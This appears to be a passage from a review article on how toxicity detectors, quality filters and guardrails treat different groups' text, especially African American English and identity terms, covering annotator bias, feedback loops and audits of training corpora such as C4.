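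It depends on four conditions. The outcome is known only for the people selected, and it is measured fairly. The decision-maker holds one group to a different standard but otherwise judges well, and has relevant information, in this case from the interview, that the algorithm never sees.

The result changes if the algorithm learns to predict the manager's decisions instead. The manager hired four out of five white applicants and two out of five Black applicants, and the algorithm copies that bias. The same thing happens if the data scientist records a productivity of zero for everyone the manager turned away. Rambachan and Roth found this pattern in a simulation based on police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. As they made the simulated officers more biased against African Americans, an algorithm trained on whether searches found contraband rated fewer African Americans as high-risk.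 Algorithms trained on the decision to search, or on data that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, rated more of them as high-risk.

Some moderation systems resemble the police case. A detector flags posts, human reviewers check the flagged ones, and the developer trains the next detector on the reviewers' verdicts. In the corpus from the start of this section, accurate reviewers would find that 46 per cent of flagged mainstream texts were objectionable but only 14 per cent of flagged dialect texts. A new detector trained on these verdicts could learn to treat dialect as less suspicious than the old one did. If the developer skipped the review and trained on the flags, the new detector would learn that 28 per cent of dialect texts and 9 per cent of mainstream texts are objectionable.

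Even with review, a full reversal is less likely for text than for hiring. The old and new detectors read the same words, so the old one has no extra information like that from a job interview. Review then corrects the bias, but there is no reason to expect an overshoot. A reversal is more plausible when a small classifier learns from texts that a much larger model selected, since the large model picks up cues that the small one misses. Rambachan and Roth also warn that their conclusion may fail if the decision-maker relies on stereotypes or judges one group less accurately, as a detector that misreads a dialect does.

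The argument also does not help a group whose text a developer deletes before training a language model, because the model learns only from the remaining text and has no later outcome to learn from. The closest equivalent is a harsh detector that catches so much objectionable dialect text that the remainder is unusually clean. The corpus then gives a better impression of the dialect but contains less of it.

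### What the models leave out

In all of these models, someone outside the loop can measure the drift. Taori and Hashimoto compare each round with the original human labels, and Yi and colleagues know the true coefficients because they chose them. Developers often have no such reference. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores as labels for new toxicity datasets, trained models on those labels, and graded the models with Perspective. In that setup, a loop could drift a long way even as every published score improved.

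The quantities in the formulas are also hard to measure. A developer who scrapes the web does not know how many of the new pages a model wrote, so *m* and *k* are guesses. The model-written pages come from many companies' models, each with its own filters, rather than from a single predecessor. A commercial pipeline applies several filters in sequence, as Reflection's does, and a rule about page length or punctuation can remove a dialect as effectively as a toxicity score. Fine-tuning and further rounds of human rating follow pretraining and could weaken or strengthen the effect. People also learn which words trigger a moderation tool and spell them differently, so human writing changes, although the theorems require it to stay fixed.

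The largest gap in these theories is that none predicts how filtering a corpus changes the finished model. A dialect can fall from 1 per cent of a corpus to 0.79 per cent, but losing a fifth of its text may make no difference to a model trained on billions of words of the dialect, and a great deal to one trained on very few. The theories also don't predict how a model is affected by the link between dialect and objectionable content, which in the example amounts to a difference of 0.3 percentage points. Finding out how much such differences matter requires training models on filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus and comparing how they treat each group.

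## Tests of detectors on different groups' text

The dialect example used invented error rates. Researchers measure real ones by giving a detector text written by or about different groups and comparing its mistakes. The earliest tests swapped identity words in simple sentences. Later tests compared varieties of English, using text that doesn't have to name any group.

### Identity words

Jigsaw staff investigated the failure on "I am a gay man" in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018). They studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. Nearly 10 per cent of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training set was similar, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic,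 so a classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would usually have been right. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also at least four times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, while "feminist" and "atheist" were about equally common in both.

To measure the bias, they generated 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by inserting different identity words into templates such as "I hate all ..." and "I am a ... person, ask me anything". Because each template fixed the true label and only the identity word varied, any difference in the scores must come from that word. They then added up the absolute differences between the classifier's false positive rate for each word and its overall false positive rate. A total of zero would mean that harmless sentences had the same chance of being flagged whichever group they mentioned.

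Their paper also shows how a common accuracy measure, AUC, can hide bias. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. In a simulated example, a detector gives higher scores to all comments about short people, toxic or not. It reaches an AUC of 0.93 on comments about short people alone, and the same on comments about tall people alone. When the comments are pooled, the AUC drops to 0.79, because some harmless comments about short people outrank toxic comments about other people. A developer who tests each group separately and then applies one threshold to the whole corpus would miss this bias.

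Template sentences are much simpler than real comments, and they test only how a detector handles text about a group. A detector could pass these tests and still misjudge text written by the group's members.

### Tweets in African American English

Two studies from 2019 tested detectors on African American English (AAE), a variety with its own consistent grammar and vocabulary. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Sap, Card and colleagues, used two collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers. The smaller has about 25,000 tweets, each marked as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the larger has about 100,000, each marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers used a separate program to estimate whether each tweet was in AAE or in what they call white-aligned English, then trained a classifier on each collection.

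The classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46.3 per cent of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of white-aligned ones. It also failed to flag 7.9 per cent of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labelled hateful or offensive, but only 1.1 per cent of such AAE tweets. With the larger collection, the rates of wrongful "abusive" labels were 26.0 per cent for AAE tweets and 4.5 per cent for white-aligned ones.

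Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first classifier was right about 94.3 per cent of the AAE tweets and 87.5 per cent of the white-aligned ones. The high accuracy on AAE tweets is compatible with the 46.3 per cent error rate only if the workers labelled no more than about one in eight of those tweets non-offensive. The sample is unusual because its creators gathered tweets by searching for terms from a list of hate speech. The 46.3 per cent figure therefore cannot be applied to ordinary web text.

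Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections, including the same two. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language a statistical model had rated as mostly "black-aligned" or mostly "white-aligned". The classifiers gave nearly every negative label more often to black-aligned tweets than to white-aligned ones. The one clear exception was a racism label that its classifier almost never used.

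The researchers suspected that a few frequent words might explain the gap, so they repeated the test on tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which many African Americans use casually, and separately on tweets containing "bitch". The table gives the percentage of black-aligned tweets, then of white-aligned tweets, that received each label.

| Collection and label | All tweets | Tweets with the "-a" word | Tweets with "bitch" |
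|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, hate speech | 4.9 / 1.9 | 57.8 / 64.5 | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Smaller, offensive | 17.3 / 6.5 | 41.8 / 34.7 | 98.8 / 99.1 |
| Larger, hateful | 11.1 / 6.1 | 91.2 / 93.0 | 7.4 / 2.7 |
| Larger, abusive | 17.8 / 8.0 | 8.6 / 6.7 | 92.5 / 96.8 |

When the comparison is limited to tweets containing the same word, most gaps shrink and several reverse. But a developer who deletes everything with either negative label would notice no difference, since these classifiers flag almost every tweet containing the "-a" word or "bitch", whoever wrote it. This affects black-aligned tweets more because they contain both words more often. The "-a" word appears in 2.25 per cent of black-aligned tweets and 0.15 per cent of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7 and 0.5 per cent. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave one of its two negative labels to 22.2 per cent of black-aligned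 tweets and 8.4 per cent of white-aligned ones, a gap of nearly 14 percentage points. The two words can account for about 3 of those points, so most of the gap must come from other words, or from features of the dialect that are not offensive.

Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the larger collection by topic and found that some topics were disproportionately associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive. A classifier trained on those labels could penalise text for its topic as well as its dialect.

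### From annotators to labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues suspected that the workers had misread the dialect, so they had three separate groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly. Workers who saw only the text judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of their ratings of AAE tweets. The figure was 33.1 per cent among workers who were shown the dialect and 30.1 per cent among those encouraged to consider race.

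So a sizeable part of how offensive annotators rate a text depends on what they know about its author. The experiment does not establish which ratings were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Annotators' beliefs also affect their ratings. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their politics and values. They then had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.57 in the larger group of raters). The effects were weaker for AAE posts, which conservative raters in the second study found somewhat more offensive and more racist.

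White and Black raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, which the researchers had not expected. Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore do little by itself to change the labels on AAE. Annotators' gender may also matter. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur, 2024) describes earlier work in which male annotators relied more on slurs and swearwords when deciding what was offensive. In that work, a model trained only on women's labels performed 1.8 per cent better.

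*Annotators with Attitudes* then compared Perspective's scores with different raters' judgements. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them, a difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. On AAE posts, the scores were closer to the ratings of people who believe there is one correct way to use English. The researchers call this comparison a pilot study.

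Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, tried to trace classifier errors back to annotators. First, 857 Americans rated eight social groups for warmth and competence, then judged whether 56 posts about those groups were hate speech. Each extra point of perceived competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3 per cent more hate labels on posts about that group.

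The researchers next studied 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 trained annotators had labelled. Nobody had recorded these annotators' stereotypes, so the researchers estimated society's stereotypes from Wikipedia by measuring how closely each group's name was linked to words for warmth and competence. Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with weak links to either. However, posts that mentioned groups stereotyped as competent were less likely to get a hate label, the reverse of the first result. The researchers suggest that trained annotators do not see such groups as typical targets of hate.

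Finally, they trained a classifier on these labels 100 times, each time testing it on posts it had not seen. It more often flagged harmless posts about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent, and it also missed more of the hatred aimed at them.

The annotators may not be the only cause, because the classifier was built on BERT, a language model that could have learned the same stereotypes from the large amount of general text it was trained on. The study shows that stereotypes and errors are correlated, but it cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of BERT.

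### Replacing the annotators with models

If human annotators' prejudices bias the labels, a developer might have a language model label the text instead. In *GUS-Net*, Powers, Mavani and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for avoiding human annotators. Their detector marks the words in a sentence that express a generalisation, an unfair description or a stereotype.

The researchers built the training set almost entirely with models. They prompted Mistral-7B, a small model, to act as a biased writer, specifying a type of bias, a target group, a kind of statement and a tone. They chose it because it had few safeguards against writing biased text. It also wrote 1,294 fair sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled all 3,739 sentences, using a short definition and four worked examples for each category. The definition of a generalisation included "adjectives/descriptors", so it can cover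 "hard-working immigrants", which the paper discusses as a compliment that may imply a stereotype. The researchers then trained a version of BERT on the labelled sentences.

The finished detector's F1 scores were 0.90 for stereotypes, 0.74 for generalisations and 0.61 for unfairness. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of the target material that the detector finds). The detector found only about half of the words labelled unfair.

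Since GPT-4o supplied the labels, these scores mostly measure how well the small detector reproduces GPT-4o's judgements of Mistral's sentences. If GPT-4o consistently overlooked stereotypes about one group, a detector that copied the omission would score higher than one that corrected it. The range of biased writing that Mistral produces also limits what the detector can learn, and the scores are weak evidence of its accuracy on text that people wrote. The procedure replaces individual annotators' quirks with the judgements of one model, which was itself trained on human text and human ratings.

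### One slur, different speakers

Some text can't be labelled correctly without knowing who wrote it. Members of a group often reclaim a slur against them, using it as a joke, a greeting or a name for themselves, while the same word from an outsider remains an insult. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested this with tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned 109 tweets into templates and inserted eight slurs into each. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting tweets twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the author did not.

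The annotators judged 15.5 per cent of the posts harmful if an insider had written them and 82.4 per cent if an outsider had. The words were identical, so a detector that uses only the text must misclassify many posts in one case or the other.

All five detectors tested (Perspective, the open classifier Detoxify, and the language models GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral) leaned towards the outsider's reading. When GPT-3.5 judged the text alone, only 18 per cent of its flags on insiders' posts were correct. The language models reacted more to the slur itself than to how it was used. The particular slur explained at least 19 per cent of the variation in each model's scores, but no more than 5 per cent of the variation in the annotators' judgements.

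Telling the language models that an insider had written the post helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised GPT-3.5's F1 on insiders' posts to 0.47 and LLaMA 2's to 0.53. A web corpus rarely makes clear whether an author is an insider, so a developer could seldom supply this information.

Two features of the test make the detectors look worse than they might in use. The researchers chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, which guarantees many errors for Detoxify and probably for similar classifiers. They also report that performance was worst, with no F1 score above 0.24, on posts whose wording shows that the writer belongs to the group, for example through "us". But the published figures imply that only 15 of these 464 posts were harmful, and F1 depends partly on precision, which drops automatically when harmful posts are rare. The same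 figures imply that GPT-3.5 flagged about 60 per cent of the harmless posts in this subset, fewer than in the full set, so the models seem to have made some use of the cue, though far too little.

### Detectors in recent use

The gap for plain identity words has narrowed in at least one product, Perspective. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier test, HateCheck, Perspective sometimes over-flagged text about particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any of them. It still made errors on reclaimed slurs and on text quoting or answering hate speech. HateCheck did not cover dialect or veiled hatred.

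Their own audit is less reassuring. They sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to Perspective. All five frequently relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services too often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies to hate speech, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hatred expressed without slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. The OpenAI and Google models tested date from 2023, so newer versions may behave differently.

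Older classifiers are still in circulation, and their errors persist. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, an openly available classifier trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Its average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 AAE tweets and 0.15 for 10,000 in standard American English. Its average identity-hate score was nearly nine times as high for the AAE tweets. Identity words also still affected the toxicity score. A sentence about a "Christian guy" pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, which rose to 0.90 when "Christian" was changed to "Muslim". A filter using the common threshold of 0.7 would delete only the "Muslim" version.

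*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) is the largest comparison across dialects of language models acting as judges. The researchers took statements that people had already rated for toxicity and converted them into 60 varieties of ten language groups, mostly by machine translation or by programs that apply a dialect's grammar rules. Three fairly small models rated each version from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on a dialect with its accuracy on the standard variety and subtracted the average difference from 100 per cent. This "dialectal consistency" averaged an encouraging 96 per cent, but the models' agreement with the human ratings averaged only 49 per cent.

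The consistency score compares how often a model is wrong but not in which direction, so a high score does not show that the models treated dialects fairly. A model that underrated half the standard sentences and overrated half the dialect ones would score a perfect 100. Still, the results do not show that dialects always fare worse. Phi-3, the smallest model, did best on a non-standard variety in eight of the ten language groups. Some of this may be chance, since the Finnish group, for example, had 24 varieties and one of them could easily come out ahead of the standard.

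Newer studies find a preference against AAE in tasks close to toxicity detection. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so act as the curator in the loops described earlier. These models matched human preferences about 4 per cent less often on AAE text than on mainstream English, and they often gave the AAE version of a text the lower score. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favoured standard English continuations even after a passage in AAE. The strongest trigger for this was several negatives used together, as in "ain't nobody", which is ordinary grammar and not rude.

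Neither study tested how the models judge toxicity. Together they indicate that dialect probably still affects larger models, but they do not measure how many harmless AAE texts a current model would remove if a developer used it as a filter.

### What a gap in flag rates can prove

Most of these dialect tests use another classifier to identify dialect. Both 2019 studies and Ghimire's used a model that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from tweets with locations and census data on the neighbourhoods they came from. It learned which words were typical of areas with many Black or many white residents. In Ghimire's sample, it assigned the one-word tweet "Smh" (short for "shaking my head") to AAE with 90 per cent probability. Davidson and colleagues warn that the model may identify race partly by the same words that toxicity classifiers treat as abusive. If so, it would put tweets with those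 words in the AAE sample, making the gap look larger than it is for the dialect as a whole.

Besides the tweets sorted by dialect, Sap and colleagues used 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their own race, which provided a partial check on the dialect model. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave AAE tweets an average 38.7 per cent probability of being offensive, against 18.5 per cent for white-aligned tweets. When the tweets were grouped by users' stated race, the averages were 20.0 per cent for African American users and 13.5 per cent for white users. The dialect model alone therefore does not explain the gap. The gap is smaller by stated race, as one would expect if many African Americans write many of their tweets in standard English, but the dialect model may also have inflated the first comparison.

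A higher flag rate also does not prove a higher error rate. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of offensive tweets and wrongly flags 4 per cent of harmless ones in both groups. By the formula given earlier, it would produce Davidson's flag rates of 17.3 and 6.5 per cent if 15.5 per cent of black-aligned tweets and 2.9 per cent of white-aligned ones were offensive. If 3 per cent were offensive in both groups and the detector still caught 90 per cent of those, the same flag rates would mean that it wrongly flagged 15 per cent of harmless black-aligned tweets and 4 per cent of harmless white-aligned ones.

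Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 3 per cent of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. That favours the second explanation, although "offensive" is a broader term than "abusive". Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in one dialect are no more toxic on average than those in another, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. Ghimire assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Equal flag rates would not prove fairness either, because the groups may differ in how often they post racist tweets. Davidson and colleagues expected more of these in the white-aligned sample, since African Americans are often the targets of racism, so a fair detector of racism should flag that sample more often.

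Human labels do not fully solve the problem, because the annotators may share the bias under test. If they wrongly marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, a classifier that agrees with them is scored as correct, and its measured false positive rate is too low.

Matched pairs avoid much of this. "She at the library studying" and "She is at the library studying" mean the same thing, so a detector that scores them differently is responding to grammar. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 per cent toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6 per cent, though AAE speakers understand both as harmless. Pairs have to sound natural to speakers of the dialect, which automatic conversion does not guarantee. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* therefore restricts its test to examples that annotators judged natural.

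Tests on pairs show whether a detector responds to dialect, but not how much of a real corpus it will flag. That amount depends on how often the triggering words and constructions occur. Most of the tests with real writing used tweets, which are short, informal and full of slang, whereas a training corpus is mostly web pages.

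## Audits of what filters remove from training corpora

Researchers audit a filter by running it over the kind of web text that developers train on and counting how much it removes for each group. They have audited toxicity detectors as well as filters that select for "quality" or for English, which can also change a group's share of the corpus.

### The C4 word list

An early audit examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers had cleaned with a public list of "bad" words originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without the list. The list reduced C4 from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, removing about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text. Deleted documents were on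 average more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because one listed word is enough to delete a whole document and longer documents are more likely to contain one.

The researchers sorted 100,000 deleted documents into clusters by vocabulary. Only 31 per cent of the documents fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than those that mentioned other kinds of identity. The researchers also read a small sample of 50 deleted documents and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and so had been deleted by mistake.

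The gap between dialects was much wider. Using the same dialect classifier as the 2019 tweet studies, Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English (AAE), 32 per cent of those in what the classifier calls Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English.

By these figures, AAE fell from about 0.11 to 0.07 per cent of C4's documents, so it was already very rare before the list was applied. Earlier cleaning steps may have contributed to its rarity. C4's makers also dropped lines without closing punctuation and pages that a language identifier rated less than 99 per cent likely to be English, but the audit did not cover those steps.

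### Whose websites score poorly

Web pages rarely come with information about their authors, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page and extracted the creators' interests, occupations and countries from that page. They then applied ten filters from earlier language models to another page from each site. Six of the filters score quality and four identify English, but none detects toxicity.

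In one audit, researchers simulated deleting the lowest-scoring tenth of pages for most filters. A classifier like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 would have removed 33 per cent of home inspectors' pages and about 24 per cent of estate agents'. When the researchers kept only the top tenth, 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages survived. The classifier had been trained to treat Wikipedia, books and pages linked to by Reddit users as high quality, so it gave text a high score partly for covering the same topics as those sources. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality filters that use a trained model.

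Several filters also gave low scores to pages from Asia. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many East Asian sites in the sample sold industrial equipment, a topic that scored poorly everywhere, but Asian pages still had the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages contained names of people and places that the identifiers did not recognise as English, and others included text in a second language.

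The filters mostly favoured individuals' pages over organisations', although the researchers had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford editors. A set of rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, for example, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. Contrary to another expectation, a country's wealth did not predict its pages' scores. The researchers did not examine race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

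### African American English in newer corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, extended the work on C4 to 12 open, mostly English corpora. They used the same dialect classifier and counted a document as AAE if AAE was its most likely label. The highest share of AAE documents was 0.18 per cent, in RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web text. C4 had 0.07 per cent and the first RedPajama corpus 0.007 per cent. FineWeb-Edu, whose makers kept only pages that a classifier rated as educational, had 0.0009 per cent, or about one document in 110,000.

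Comparing the corpora suggests that stricter filtering leaves less African American English (AAE), but the corpora also come from different sources. C4 allows a cleaner test because it exists in versions with and without word-list filtering. The filter cut the number of AAE documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37 per cent, which is close to the figure Dodge and colleagues reported. It also changed which grammatical features remained. Sentences that omit "is", as in "he running", were the most common AAE feature in the unfiltered text and became much less common after filtering.

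Deas and colleagues took African American English (AAE) documents from RedPajama-v2 and an equal number in mainstream English, and scored both sets with 16 filters. Most of the filters judge quality, some by prompting a language model for a rating. One identifies English, and another is Dolma's toxicity classifier. Thirteen of the 16, including those two, were more likely to remove the AAE documents than the mainstream English ones.

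The researchers compared average scores and did not set thresholds and count deletions, so the result shows the direction of each filter's bias but not how many documents a developer would lose. The 13 filters are also not independent, since several used Wikipedia or the same collection of web pages as training examples of good text. The AAE documents were about a third shorter on average, which could explain part of the gap, because Lucy and colleagues had found that longer pages score higher on nearly all filters that use a trained model.

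### What the dialect classifier had found

A more serious problem is that some of the documents may not have been in AAE at all. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with linguistics training to read 1,054 of the C4 documents that the classifier had selected. The table shows how often they found any feature of AAE.

| Classifier's probability that the text is AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which readers found AAE |
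|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

The readers confirmed fewer than half of the documents in every row, and the fewest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the documents they rejected were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier relies on words typical of Black neighbourhoods, so a list made up almost entirely of such words presumably scores higher than real AAE prose, which consists mostly of words common to all English.

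This weakens the result for the 16 filters. The test used only documents that the classifier gave at least an 80 per cent probability of being AAE, and readers had confirmed less than a third of the C4 documents in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents in the test were something else, and a quality filter that gave a low score to a list of search terms was working as intended. The finding that 13 of 16 filters disfavour AAE is therefore better evidence of how filters treat text containing certain words than of how they treat the dialect. Dodge and colleagues' figure of 42 per cent depends on the same classifier and deserves similar caution.

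AAE may also be rarer in these corpora than the published shares suggest. But the readers saw only documents the classifier had picked out, so nobody knows how much AAE it missed.

In a second experiment, which relied less on the classifier, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the transcripts, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The experiment had no matching transcripts from speakers of mainstream English, so it cannot measure bias against the dialect, but it shows that genre affects what the filters keep. Transcripts of everyday speech are scarce online, and the researchers suggest that a developer's choice of sources may affect the amount of AAE in the training data more than the choice of filter does.

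The AAE that remains in C4 is also a poor sample of how people speak. The readers judged that 51 per cent of the texts in which they found AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written, and some of the rest were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12 per cent of the documents that the classifier labelled AAE shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics.

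### What developers disclose

Independent audits depend on developers publishing their filters, and few now do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and sorted the methods for reducing harmful content into eight types. These include training only on trusted sources, word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned websites and internal safety policies. The reports for ten of the models in their overview, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any such filtering of training data.

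By one account, developers became more open about how they filtered data after researchers began to criticise web corpora around 2021, but later became less so. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, says that heuristics and classifiers were used to remove harmful or low-quality content, but omits the details needed to repeat the process. Dolma was an exception. Its developers published their toxicity classifier and checked how it treated different dialects of English. Audit results therefore apply to public filters, many of them several years old, and may not hold for the private filters that large companies use today.

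### Whose names the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for people listed in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth, and divided them into four groups by gender and by Western or "post-colonial" origin. Each sample of roughly 103,000 documents contained about 128,000 mentions of these people. The table gives the percentage of each group's mentions that a filter removed.

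| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
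| Quality, compared with OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

The first five rows cover filters aimed at harmful content, and in each of them a group of women has the highest rate. For Perspective, the difference is only 0.02 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. For the C4 list, Dolma's classifier and Profanity-check, another public classifier, Western women lost about two to four times the share that Western men did.

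Some of this difference reflects the filters' purpose. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material is not necessarily harmful. Other deletions look like errors. The phrase "married to" was the second most frequent match for the Hatebase list, a refined version of a list meant to catch hate speech.

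Filtering with the C4 list reduces women's share of the mentions only slightly, from 21.5 per cent to 21.2 per cent. But the researchers removed single sentences, whereas C4's makers deleted whole documents, which would remove many more names. The test also provides little information about people without a Wikidata entry, or about who wrote the text.

The choice of detector affects which text is removed as well as how much. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, even though developers use both to find toxic text.

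### Four filters and three guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit, tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences from the same release of Common Crawl. Guardrails are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The filters were the two word lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier built on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from an academic project. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

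| System | Cisgender / transgender | Men / women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 / 76.8 | 47.3 / 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 / 3.5 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 / 20.5 | 23.5 / 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 / 38.1 | 19.4 / 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 / 48.1 | 31.3 / 43.3 | 65.9 |
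| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 / 68.3 | 42.1 / 56.5 | 98.7 |

The C4 list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than those about men. The other three filters showed little or no gap in either comparison. The rates for Central Americans were the most extreme. Llama Guard flagged 95.9 per cent of sentences about them, compared with 26.2 per cent of sentences about people from other regions.

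These percentages do not describe ordinary web text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the C4 list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 per cent of mentions, not half of them. The 2026 audit calculated its rates on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. (The published figures do not fit that description perfectly. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to 100 per cent or more, but for men they add up to about 77.)

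Comparing only flagged sentences can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the C4 list flags 2 per cent of all sentences about each of two groups. The other filters flag a further 2 per cent of sentences about the first group but only 0.5 per cent about the second. The list then accounts for 50 per cent of flagged sentences about the first group and 80 per cent about the second, although it flags both groups at the same rate. The real difference between transgender and cisgender mentions could therefore be smaller or larger than the difference in the table.

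The sentences may also differ in content from group to group. The C4 list consists largely of sexual terms, and its flags overlapped with the guardrails' flags far more than any other filter's did. If the sampled sentences about women or transgender people came from sexual pages more often, both kinds of system would flag them more often even with no false positives. The near-uniform result for Central America could come from a few pages that repeat similar sexual text. Separating these explanations would require measuring false positives for each group.

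### What two readers would have kept

For the audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of deleting it. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged.

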